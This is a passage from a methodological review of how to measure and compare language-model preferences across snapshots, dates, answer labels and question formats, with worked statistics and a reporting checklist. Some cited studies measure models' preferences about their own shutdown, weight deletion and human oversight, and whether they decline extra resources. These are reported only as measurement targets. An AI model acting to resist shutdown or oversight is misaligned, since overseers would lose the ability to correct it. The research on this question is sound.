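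A study that finds no drift should also report how much drift it could have missed. Suppose the share choosing the library rises by 1 point, again with a standard error of 2. The 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +4.3, so the data are compatible with a change of up to about 4.3 points. Kaplan reports this larger limit as an equivalence bound. Readers can compare the bound with the size of change that would matter, which they could not do if the study reported only "no significant change".

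In his experiments, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. Qwen with reasoning declined the extra resources about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little. Preference studies often involve near ties, where answers vary much more, so they would usually need more questions to reach the same precision.

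A null from repeated runs on one server can be too narrow for comparing dates. Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different server instances and found differences of up to about 3 points. Zhu and Zhang found that the repeatability of hosted rankings varied from day to day. Researchers who repeat their questions only once, on one day, might mistake an ordinary difference between servers for a change in the model. Several repeats on several days give a more realistic null.

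The null result also applies only to the settings and questions that the researcher tested, and a drift test that uses a single average or a single effort level can miss a large change. When three quarters of the medical answers in the training data were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on scored 1.2 points lower than a copy trained on correct answers, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same two copies differed by 30.4 points. An earlier, smaller run that pooled seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear overall change even after training on entirely harmful advice, but the score for declining extra resources fell by about 18 points.

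Kaplan did not test provider updates. An outside researcher could use his method to detect whether answers changed more than chance would explain, but not to determine whether the provider changed the weights, the instructions or the servers.

### When a company withdraws a snapshot

Companies eventually withdraw old snapshots, and researchers can then compare other models with them only by using saved answers. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots from March 2023 to April 2024, and GPT-4o snapshots from May and August 2024, on moral dilemmas. Researchers can repeat that comparison only while OpenAI still offers all these versions.

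Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the replies of both versions, so other researchers can still apply a new parser or count refusals differently, but they cannot ask a withdrawn model a new question. Suppose that an old snapshot chose the library 70% of the time, and the researcher had always listed it as option A. A pull of 0.85 towards "A", in score units at temperature 1, would produce the same 70% without any preference for libraries. Researchers would have to reverse the options to tell these explanations apart, which is impossible once the snapshot is withdrawn.

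Testing the replacement cannot show what the old model preferred either. If a researcher tests it with both orders and it chooses the library 50% of the time, the drop from 70% could reflect a change of preference, the better procedure, or both. Testing the replacement with the old procedure as well would make the two results comparable, but both would have that procedure's flaws, so a change in label pull between the two snapshots would still look like a change of preference.

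Researchers can avoid this by testing both snapshots with the new procedure while the company still offers them. With such overlaps, a chain of comparisons can connect models that were never available at the same time. If a score rises 5 points from snapshot A to B in one study and falls 3 points from B to C in a later one, the estimated change from A to C is a rise of 2 points. The uncertainty grows with each link. If both changes have a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, their sum has a standard error of 2.8 points.

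The chain also assumes that B gave the same answers in both studies, and the results for Sonnet 4.6 show that a fixed name does not guarantee this, so researchers need to repeat some of the first study's questions on B in the second study. For open-weight models, they can keep the files and rerun the old version, although software and hardware may add small differences.

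## The same preferences asked in different formats

Two researchers can test the same snapshot on the same day and still report different preferences if they ask in different formats. Mazeika and colleagues used paired choices and concluded that large models have coherent preferences. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which earning the most points also brought one of six kinds of outcome. Five were penalties, such as shutdown or closer human oversight, and one was a reward. Of the 48 combinations of model and outcome, only five showed coherent trade-offs, and 26 showed no detectable trade-offs. But the two studies also used different models and outcomes, so the format may not explain the disagreement.

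Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the format. (This is not the Huang who studied yes/no verdicts.) The 15 outcomes concern the model's own possible welfare and include shutdown, deletion of its weights, losing its memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing conversation. Hung put every outcome to eight models in five formats, five times each, which produced 11,400 replies to score. All requests used temperature 1 with reasoning on. They ran within 102 minutes, so gradual drift is unlikely to explain differences between formats.

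| Format | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Choose between two described states, using the *Utility Engineering* prompt | Thurstone utility |
| Numeric ramp | Pick 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, where one choice also brings the outcome at an intensity from 0 to 10 | Switch point |
| Verbal ramp | Play the same game, with the intensity in words | Switch point |
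| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predict which of two states it is about to choose | Thurstone utility |

The switch point is the intensity at which a model stops taking the most points. If it takes three points when the shutdown has an intensity of 4 but only two points at an intensity of 6, its switch point is about 5.

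These scores have different units, so Hung standardised them by rescaling each model's scores in each format to have the same average and spread.

### Dividing the variance

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in the 1960s to study the reliability of tests. If several examiners mark the same students' essays and rank the students differently, one examiner's marks are a poor guide to another's. In Hung's study, the models correspond to the students and the formats to the examiners.

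The theory divides the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, among the possible sources of that spread. The table illustrates each source with the library example and gives its share of the variance in Hung's data.

| Source | What it would mean for the library | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All models favour the library in all formats | 17.9% |
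| Format and outcome | All models favour the library more in forced choices than in other formats | 29.7% |
| Model and outcome | One model favours the library more than other models do, in all formats | 2.7% |
| Model, format and outcome | One model favours the library more than other models do, but only in forced choices | 18.6% |
| Repetition | A model's score changes when the same questions are sent again | 31.1% |

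Only two of these sources concern lasting differences between models. Let V(mo) be the variance for model and outcome, which is the same in every format, and V(mfo) the variance for model, format and outcome. The share of the model-specific variance that depends on the format is

V(mfo) / (V(mo) + V(mfo)) = 0.1963 / (0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6%

Some formats give noisier scores than others, which can make preferences seem to depend on the format when they do not. To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model used one set of preferences to answer in all five formats. The share averaged 27.8% across the simulations, and the 95th percentile was 36.5%. The highest was 44.2%, about half the share in the real data.

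### How many formats would be enough?

The generalisability coefficient estimates how far a result would survive a change of format. It runs from 0 to 1. With F formats and R repetitions, and V(e) as the variance between repetitions, it is

G = V(mo) / (V(mo) + V(mfo)/F + V(e)/(F × R))

Averaging over more formats reduces both kinds of error in the formula, while more repetitions reduce only V(e). For Hung's five formats and five repetitions, the coefficient is 0.348. Doubling the repetitions would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

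For one format and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.051. Hung applies this figure to earlier single-format studies, but those studies usually repeated their questions many times. Mikaelson and colleagues, for example, collected 50 answers at each intensity. Even unlimited repetitions in a single format would raise the coefficient only to 0.124, because V(mfo) would stay the same.

The coefficient measures the reliability of the differences between a model's ranking of the 15 outcomes and other models' rankings, because the formula leaves out preferences that all the models share. Hung describes it less precisely, as the reliability of the ranking itself. A coefficient for the ranking itself would also include the shared preferences and the error from formats that shift every model's answers in the same way. With Hung's published variances, that coefficient is 0.65 for five formats and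 five repetitions, and 0.21 for one of each. It would reach 0.80 with about 11 formats. A model's own ranking is therefore easier to establish than its differences from other models, although a single format is still unreliable for both.

The same distinction affects Hung's results for individual outcomes. The coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight but zero for four outcomes, including weight deletion, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. Hung argues that these three have the clearest practical consequences, since Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models and already lets some models end distressing conversations. But a coefficient of zero means only that the formats could not reliably distinguish the models from one another, and it would also be zero if all the models had an equally strong preference for keeping their memory. Each coefficient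 is also a rough estimate, because it rests on only five models.

### How far to trust the 87.6%

Hung ran the study alone during a research sprint in August 2026 and did not finish some planned parts, including a format that would have tested behaviour. However, Hung recorded the main analysis rules before collecting the data and kept every reply. The result does not depend on any single format or model. The share stayed between 81.3% and 93.4% with any one format left out, and between 78.4% and 92.5% with any one model left out.

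A bigger concern is that the main analysis covers only five of the eight models. The method needs a score for every combination of model, format, outcome and repetition, and Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3 were missing too many. Claude refused 18.4% of the requests. Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1%, and often failed because it reached the length limit.

The other models were versions of GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. Their average rankings were fairly similar, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Claude's correlations with them were only 0.13 to 0.54. The share that depends on the format rises when the models are similar, as do the response-bias percentages that Meyer and colleagues reported, so a more varied group might have produced a share lower than 87.6%.

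Standardising the scores also affects the result, because it removes any difference in how strongly models favour one outcome over another. A nearly indifferent model then looks as decisive as any other. Gemini answered exactly zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, but standardising stretched its few other answers to the same spread as a full set of scores. This could exaggerate the effect of the format, but it cannot explain most of the result, because the share was still at least 81.3% without the exchange-rate questions.

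### Are the formats interchangeable?

The estimate of 38 formats assumes that Hung's five are a random sample from a larger set of interchangeable formats. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* describes such a set as observations that a decision maker would accept as substitutes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is stricter and requires prompt variants to share the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Hung's formats differ in answer format and scoring method, so they don't meet this condition.

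The model also compares different things in the two formats. In a forced choice, it compares a shutdown with another outcome, while in the ramps it compares a shutdown of a given intensity with a point in a game. If a model treated "5 out of 10" as equally bad whether it described a shutdown or criticism, its switch point would be the same for both, even if it strongly preferred criticism to a shutdown in a forced choice. The two formats would then give different results even though the model's preferences had not changed.

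Correlations between the formats, calculated from the average scores of all eight models, show a similar division. Forced choice correlated at 0.99 with self-prediction, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numeric ramp and −0.29 with the verbal ramp. Hung had to write new wording for favourable outcomes in the verbal ramp and could not completely rule out that its scores were reversed. A reversal could explain the negative correlation, but not the lack of agreement between forced choice and the numeric ramp.

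The number of formats needed therefore depends on which ones a researcher adds. Adding many small variations of the forced choice would probably make the results look more consistent, but would not show whether they hold in a ramp. The estimate of 38 is best read as a sign that five very different formats are far too few to compare these models reliably.

### What this says about label wording

Hung's study does not measure the effect of label wording. The forced choices use letters and the ramps use digits, but the two formats also differ in the question and the scoring method. Hung planned to vary the wording within each format but tested only one version.

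The 87.6% is neither an estimate of the label effect nor an upper limit on it, because it may leave out some label effects. If a model tends to answer "3" in the numeric ramp, all its switch points for unwanted outcomes rise, but standardising removes most of a rise that affects every outcome equally. Swapping the digits would not be a simple check for this tendency, because "3" is both the answer label and the number of points.

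Comparing the two intensity scales comes closer to testing wording alone, because the game and the answer digits stay the same. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested nine models on both scales, with pain as the penalty for taking the most points. When the intensity was a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o usually took the most points if the pain was mild and usually gave them up if it was severe. When the intensity ranged from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", GPT-4o took the points less often as the pain increased but did not clearly switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched on both scales. The wording of the scale can therefore change whether a model appears to make a trade-off, though not for every model.

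### Ratings, choices and free answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared three formats across 5,144 everyday, moral and AI-related situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". They also chose between two responses labelled A and B, shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers without seeing any options. In a situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and support. In the paired choices, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The answer GLM-4.7 wrote itself was mainly about getting legal help and regaining control.

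The researchers tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, but only 17 gave enough usable ratings and choices for this comparison. Ten of these met all the criteria for a reliable link between ratings and choices. In those ten, the model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. Ratings and choices therefore agree more often than they would by chance, but ratings do not reliably predict individual choices.

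Chetvergov and colleagues also used each model's answers to rank ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between those from ratings and free answers. Some of the difference may come from the software that identified values in the free answers. The main method found no values in almost half of them, while the alternative methods found at least one in about 97%.

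The order of the options significantly affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data for that test, although the share of "A" answers was never more than 16 percentage points from 50%. When models later chose between their own free answers and the prewritten responses, all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own. This could mean that free answers express the models' preferences well, or the models may just favour text in their own style.

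### Fifty versions of one question

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made much smaller changes. They used 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and asked similar questions about numbers and fictional cities. The models replied with the chosen item rather than an answer letter. They slightly preferred names with soft sounds, as in "bouba", to names with sharp ones, as in "kiki".

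Some preferences were similar in all five models. For example, each model chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.1 hardly changed most results in the three models that allowed it, but changing the question often changed the results. The wording accounted for about 1% to 20% of the variation in how often items won, depending on the model and the subject, and random variation accounted for most of the rest. These percentages are not directly comparable with Hung's 87.6%, which excludes random variation.

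When one supposed paraphrase asked which item the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered with the name that came first in the alphabet. It could reasonably have understood the question as a request to sort the names, so this result does not show that its preferences were unstable. "Please identify your preferred option" also gave unusual results in some comparisons, but the researchers found no clear reason.

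Blumer and colleagues then looked for the single ranking that best fitted the answers to each question. For numbers, 0.2% of choices contradicted that ranking when the model had to choose which number to put first, compared with about a third when it had to choose which one it would "personally fancy". The question least related to preference produced the most consistent answers, so consistency alone is a poor reason to choose one wording over another.

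The effect of option order also depended on the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option listed 82% of the time when the options were names, but only 51% of the time when they were cities.

### When the format rules out a refusal

In a smaller experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of twelve tasks, ranging from inventing a deep-sea creature to planning an attack on nuclear power plants. Each comparison used five templates. In one format, the models wrote freely and a second model identified their choice. In the other, they could only return one of the two options.

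A Bradley-Terry model turned the choices into ratings, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so the format did not change whether a language model preferred the task to doing nothing. However, some ratings differed in size by more than the margins of error. These differences may reflect how consistently a model chose more than how much it liked a task, since the free format gave it room to reason first.

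When the models could write freely, they often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings of those tasks were very uncertain. The restricted format produced more data by forcing a choice. But if a model would normally reject both tasks, the extra answers may reflect how it responds to a forced choice more than which task it prefers.

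## How to compare preferences across models and dates

Suppose model 1 picked the library over the park in 62% of 400 answers in March, and model 2, a newer release, picked it in 55% of 400 answers in September. The 7-point gap could come from the models, the answer labels, software changes in between, or chance. Most of the steps needed to tell these explanations apart have to happen before or during data collection.

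### State the claim

A researcher might want to claim that model 2 ranks the library lower, that it picks the library less often, or that it would give up fewer parks for a library. The first claim needs only the ranking of the options, which usually stays the same when the temperature changes. How often a model picks the library depends on temperature, labels and the treatment of refusals, so these have to match between the models. The number of parks it would give up also depends on comparisons where the model is nearly indifferent, which is where labels have the most influence. Estimating that number therefore requires more answers, and separate log-odds for each order in which the options are presented.

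Zhu and Zhang advise researchers to match the strictness of their measure to their claim. For example, a study that uses only the model's top-ranked option should not have to reproduce the whole ranking.

The claim should also specify which questions it covers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into two parts. If p(x) is the probability that a model picks the option of interest on question x, then

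total variance = variance of p(x) between questions + average of p(x)(1 − p(x))

The last term is the random variation between answers to the same question, and asking each question more times reduces its effect. Only adding different questions can reduce the effect of differences between questions. Those differences do not count as error if the claim is limited to the questions asked.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) covers 99 coding problems with five runs each. Treating the 495 runs as independent gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for coding problems in general, and about twice as wide as necessary for those 99 problems. The factors would differ for preferences, but the interval could again be too narrow for one purpose and too wide for the other. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites 2024 work in which allowing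 for repeated items more than tripled some standard errors.

### Record the system that answered

| What to record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model name requested, and model name returned with each reply | An alias can move to a new snapshot during a study |
| Provider, date and time of each request | The same name can behave differently on another service or in another month |
| The full request as sent | Client software can add text or drop a setting |
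| Temperature, top-p, seed and other settings, including defaults | They can change the measured size of a preference |
| Requested reasoning and reasoning tokens produced | A model may not reason when asked to |
| Parser code, refusals and unreadable replies | A new reply format can look like a new preference |

The returned name can be more informative than the requested one. When Zhu and Zhang requested "gpt-4.1", every reply gave the dated name gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

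They also recommend testing each important setting, because documentation can be wrong. In 270 test requests to several providers, they found four contradictions between the documentation and the models' behaviour. One model that reasoned by default exceeded a documented limit on reply length by a factor of 39. Another provider rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6.

Their own software caused a similar problem. In one round of 100 requests, the setting that should have switched off reasoning never reached the provider. They noticed because every reply hit the length limit before giving a valid ranking. With a higher limit, the replies would probably have looked normal, and a preference study could have reported answers given after reasoning as direct answers.

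The researcher should decide in advance how to treat replies without a valid choice. Suppose model 1 refused 10% of requests and picked the library in 62% of the rest. The library's share of all requests could then range from 56%, if every refusal is counted as a choice of the park, to 66%, if every refusal is counted as a choice of the library. Chetvergov and colleagues require at least 80% valid replies in each of their four sets of situations. This is a sensible minimum, but with 20% of replies missing, the range would be 20 points wide, much more than the 7-point difference between these two models.

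### Three levels of model identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that every study report how firmly it can identify its model.

| Level | What identifies the model | What the researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name only | How the service behaved during the study |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment fixed by the provider | The weights were fixed, but answers could still vary |
| L2 | Self-hosted weights with a checksum, batch-invariant kernels, and recorded hardware and software | Answers should be much more repeatable on a quiet server, but this needs testing |

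The checksum at L2 is a short code computed from the model's files, which lets other researchers confirm that they have the same ones.

The boundary between L0 and L1 is less clear than it looks in the table. Zhu and Zhang class both of their failed campaigns as L0, although the Qwen model they used had a date in its name. A dated name does not seem to be enough for L1, so a researcher should also find out what the provider promises about the name.

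L1 is usually enough for comparing average preferences if the researcher measures how much the answers vary. It does not show that the same request will return the same answer. L2 would be better, but it excludes every closed model.

### Cross the labels with both orders

The researcher should then choose four label sets, such as A/B, 1/2, plus and minus signs, and two colours, and use each set with the library listed first and with the park listed first. This gives eight versions of the question. Fifty answers to each version make 400 in total.

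Researchers need several label sets because results can differ between them even when the order is balanced, as GPT-5.6 Luna's stance did in Huang's tests. Estimating a label prior and dividing it out takes fewer requests but requires stronger assumptions.

Researchers need 16 versions to separate the effect of a label from that of its position, because they must also reverse the labels within each order.

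Both models should get the same label sets, chosen before the researcher sees any results. Otherwise, the researcher could keep the labels that produce the most interesting difference. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Baumann and colleagues found in 2025 that a dishonest researcher could reverse 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing which models and prompts to use for labelling text.

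The researcher should also mix the eight versions throughout data collection, so that drift cannot pass for an effect of the labels.

### Repeat identical requests

Researchers can measure the repeatability floor and distinguish it from drift by resending some identical requests several times on the same day and again on other days. Zhu and Zhang recommend doing this in a pilot before setting any threshold. The table adapts their eight design rules, including this one, to preferences.

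| Rule | In a preference study |
|---|---|
| Fix the model version before testing stability | Use self-hosted weights if possible, then a fixed snapshot. On other services, test only averaged scores |
| Set no threshold for something never measured | Run a pilot, simulate how often the test would pass, then fix the threshold |
| Test rankings only on options the method can distinguish | Decide in advance when two options count as tied |
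| Prefer continuous scores with a tolerance to exact matches | Compare shares or log-odds instead of requiring identical lists |
| Make averaging part of the measurement | Fix the number of repeats and how to combine them, and keep every answer |
| Choose material that contains differences to measure | Include some pairs between which a clear preference is likely |
| Report against a fixed checklist | Write "unmeasured" where there is no measurement |
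| Make software stop at input it cannot read | Do not let a parser guess |

Zhu and Zhang suggest that, in the simulation, a sound procedure should pass the test at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. They estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 requests, roughly 2% of the number they sent in their two failed campaigns, would have shown that their thresholds could not be met. A later test of that size cost them about 3 yuan.

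Applying the rules about distinguishable options to preferences can discard useful data. A tie between a library and a park suggests that the model values them about equally, and exchange rates depend on such ties. Leaving out four correct solutions to an arithmetic problem loses little, because the model has nothing to rank. Researchers should therefore keep near ties in the data for shares and exchange rates, even if they exclude them from a test of whether the ranking repeats.

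The last rule comes from a run that Zhu and Zhang had to discard. A check meant to keep rounds of requests two hours apart could not read the new request identifiers, so it allowed a gap of 10.6 minutes.

### Run the old model again, with a fixed reference

The September study should include model 1 if its provider still offers it. The researcher can then mix requests to both models over several days, using the same software and parser. This removes differences between the March and September procedures and shows whether model 1 still picks the library 62% of the time.

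An open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference. The researcher keeps its files, checksum and serving software, and asks it the same questions in every round. If its answers change by more than the repeatability floor, something in the researcher's own procedure has probably changed, such as the prompt, the parser or the server load. If its answers stay the same while model 1's change, the cause is more likely to be on the provider's side.

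The reference model should be close to a tie on some questions, because small changes show up most clearly there. A change in its results can reveal a problem, but the researcher should not try to correct for the problem by subtracting that change from those of the other models. New wording that moves the reference model by 5 points might move another model by 1 point or by 10.

### Is a gap of 7 points a difference between the models?

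The calculation starts with sampling error. In squared percentage points, the variance of each model's share is

model 1: 62 × 38 / 400 = 5.89

model 2: 55 × 45 / 400 = 6.19

The standard error of the difference is √(5.89 + 6.19) = 3.48 points, so z = 7/3.48 ≈ 2.0. This just passes the usual threshold of 1.96, so a paper might report a significant change in preferences.

Now suppose each model's true share varies between label sets with a standard deviation of 4 points, in a way specific to that model. Averaging over four label sets divides this variance by four, so it adds 4²/4 = 4 for each model:

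√(5.89 + 6.19 + 4 + 4) = 4.48, so z = 7/4.48 ≈ 1.6

Finally, suppose repeated measurements show that testing on different dates adds an uncertainty of 3 points to the difference:

√(5.89 + 6.19 + 4 + 4 + 3²) = 5.39, so z = 7/5.39 ≈ 1.3

The 95% interval for the difference now runs from about −3.6 to +17.6 points. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with a large one, so they do not show that the models have the same preference.

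Even with unlimited answers, the label and date terms would leave a standard error of √17 ≈ 4.1 points, so a 7-point gap would give a z of at most 1.7. If the researcher instead used 16 label sets and 800 answers per model, and if testing both models on the same days removed the uncertainty from dates, the standard error would fall to 2.8 points and the same gap would give a z of about 2.5.

### Where the label estimate comes from

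The next table gives invented results that fit this example, with 100 answers in each cell and half of them in each order.

| Label set | Model 1 picks library | Model 2 picks library | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| 1/2 | 65% | 62% | +3 |
| Plus/minus | 59% | 48% | +11 |
| Red/blue | 55% | 58% | −3 |
| Average | 62% | 55% | +7 |

Model 1's four shares have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, but much of this is sampling error. With 100 answers, a share near 62% has a sampling variance of about 23. Subtracting this from the observed variance of about 39 leaves about 15, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The same calculation for model 2 gives 3.8 points.

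A simpler method uses only the last column. The four differences have a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 8.8/√4 = 4.4, and the ratio of the average to its standard error is again about 1.6. But a standard deviation calculated from four numbers is very uncertain, so the t-test has a threshold of 3.18 instead of 1.96. The evidence is therefore even weaker than it would be for a z of 1.6.

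These calculations assume that the label sets are a random sample of those the claim covers, and that the labels' effects on one model are independent of their effects on the other. If both models respond to a label set in the same way, the shared effect cancels out of the difference. The calculations also assume that the date error is independent of the label and sampling errors.

The sampling term assumes 400 independent answers per model. Ten answers to each of 40 questions would contain less information about similar questions in general. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the sampling variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large. The first z would fall from 2.0 to about 1.0, before allowing for labels or dates.

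Asking both models the same questions can offset some of this loss. If both models tend to score high on the same questions, comparing them question by question gives a smaller standard error than treating their scores as unrelated (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026).

### Publish the answers and follow a checklist

Zhu and Zhang's checklist has 24 items in six groups: the model's identity, the pilot measurements, the thresholds, the definition of the measurement, the request log, and the disclosure of excluded data and costs. Software can collect eight items, seven need a pilot, and the other nine only have to be written down.

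*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* covers many of the same topics but distinguishes between requirements and recommendations. Under these guidelines, researchers must report the exact model version, the settings they configured and the date, and they must publish their prompts. They should also report default settings, publish the logged replies, repeat their experiments and include an open-weight model as a baseline.

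Preference studies should also be required to publish every reply, because a closed model may become unavailable. Each reply should come with its question, label set, order, time, returned model name and reasoning tokens. Zhu and Zhang publish derived data and checksums but provide the original replies only on request, because they first want to review the providers' terms of service. The checksums protect the record against later changes, but readers without the original replies cannot try a different parser.

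The guidelines illustrate how hard it can be to reproduce results without complete records. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 software engineering papers from 2024 that centred on language models. Eighteen used OpenAI models and had published materials. Only five of these had materials complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

The guidelines advise reviewers to treat missing version details as a minor revision in most cases. That works if the researcher recorded the details but left them out of the paper, but a revision can't supply them if nobody logged which snapshot an alias pointed to.

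Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) argue in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that a replication should recover a similar distribution of results, since identical output is unrealistic. They suggest fixing a margin in advance, such as two standard deviations around the original average. This suits preference measurements better than requiring an exact match, but the margin should also depend on how large a difference would matter. Three runs of the Gemma 4 model in one of their text-labelling tasks scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 out of 1. Two standard deviations are only about 0.002, so a replication that scored 0.510 would fail over a trivial difference. In a very noisy study, by contrast, almost any result would count as a successful replication.

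They also propose a standard prompt script, which makes studies easier to compare. When measuring preferences, however, a single script with fixed labels would reproduce the same label effect every time. Zhu and Zhang found a strong label effect in their own data, but none of their rules or checklist items requires swapping the labels. None of the eight software engineering guidelines is specifically about answer labels. Researchers who measure preferences should add label swapping to whichever checklist they follow.

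### Does the average describe any real model?

One objection to averaging across label sets is that nobody uses a model through four of them at once. In the invented table, model 1's average of 62% differs from its share with every label set. If a town council always asks its assistant to answer "1" or "2", the relevant figures are 65% and 62%, and the models hardly differ.

This objection is correct for the council, which should measure the exact configuration it uses, including the system prompt and reasoning setting. Variation between label sets is then irrelevant to its error calculation. The council would still need to vary the order of the options if its users do, and its result would apply only to that configuration.

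A paper that says model 2 likes libraries less than model 1 makes a broader claim. Measuring only with A/B labels would have given a difference of 17 points, and only with red/blue, −3. The average across label sets supports the broader claim better because it depends less on one arbitrary choice, and the variation between label sets shows how far the claim generalises. Researchers should publish the result for each label set as well as the average, so that the council can find the row it needs.

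Huang provides some evidence that averaging can recover a preference that isn't specific to the answer format. Most models ranked the dilemmas similarly in balanced yes/no answers, numerical ratings and free-text decisions. The argument for averaging is weaker where such methods disagree, as Hung's five formats did, and separate results are then more informative than a single average.

The choice of label sets also affects the average. If the researcher had included three sets of letters and one of digits, letters would have counted three times as much as digits. A simple way to check for this effect is to recompute the average without each set in turn. In the invented data, the difference falls from 7 to 3.7 points without A/B and rises to 10.3 without red/blue, so the result depends heavily on which labels the researcher chose.

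### Does crossing cost too much?

Four label sets, two orders, five wordings, three temperatures and two levels of reasoning make 240 versions of every question. Most researchers could not afford to test all of them when comparing 500 outcomes in pairs.

But crossing does not have to add requests. The 400 answers in the example cost about the same whether they all use one version or are divided among eight. Dividing them makes the result for each version less precise but the overall comparison more informative. Researchers can also fully cross the factors that matter most and vary the others at random. Since labels affect models differently, every model should get every label set, while the wording could vary between requests.

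*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a test in which language models judged the safety of 141 replies. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, reduced it by only a further 5% at 120 times the original cost.

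The choice of judge caused most of the uncertainty in that test, while the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. The proportions could be very different in a preference study without judges. A small pilot can show which factors matter, so the researcher can spend the budget on those. Repeating identical requests is often a poor use of money once the floor is known. In the same paper's exam-question test, asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using those requests for new questions and prompts.

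### When the old model is gone

If model 1 is no longer available in September, the March result still shows that the system behind that name picked the library in 62% of the recorded answers, with those prompts and settings. But that result is not enough evidence to attribute a difference in later results to a change in preference.

When a study publishes every reply, researchers can recalculate the standard errors by question and compare the two answer orders. They cannot separate the effect of the answer labels from the model's preference if they have only a pooled percentage.

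When an old study used only one order of the options, a researcher can still compare the label pull needed to explain its result with pulls measured in other studies. If a model that is no longer available gave one-letter answers at temperature 1 and picked option A 90% of the time, the pull would have to be ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. In the earlier version of Zhu and Zhang's A/B test, about 95% of the label effects were smaller than 1.4. This makes a pull of 2.2 less plausible but doesn't rule it out in another model, because the test used one model and arithmetic solutions. If the old model had picked A 60% of the time, a pull of only 0.4 would be enough to explain the result.

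Rerunning an open-weight model from the old study with the old procedure can also help. If the model gets its old score, the researcher has probably reconstructed the procedure correctly. They can then test model 2 in the same way and compare it with the March figure for model 1. Any difference could still come from label pull if the old procedure did not balance the labels, and the uncertainty about the date remains. Chetvergov and colleagues' rule for unsupported comparisons is to keep the narrower result that the data can establish, which here would be a difference between two systems under one procedure.
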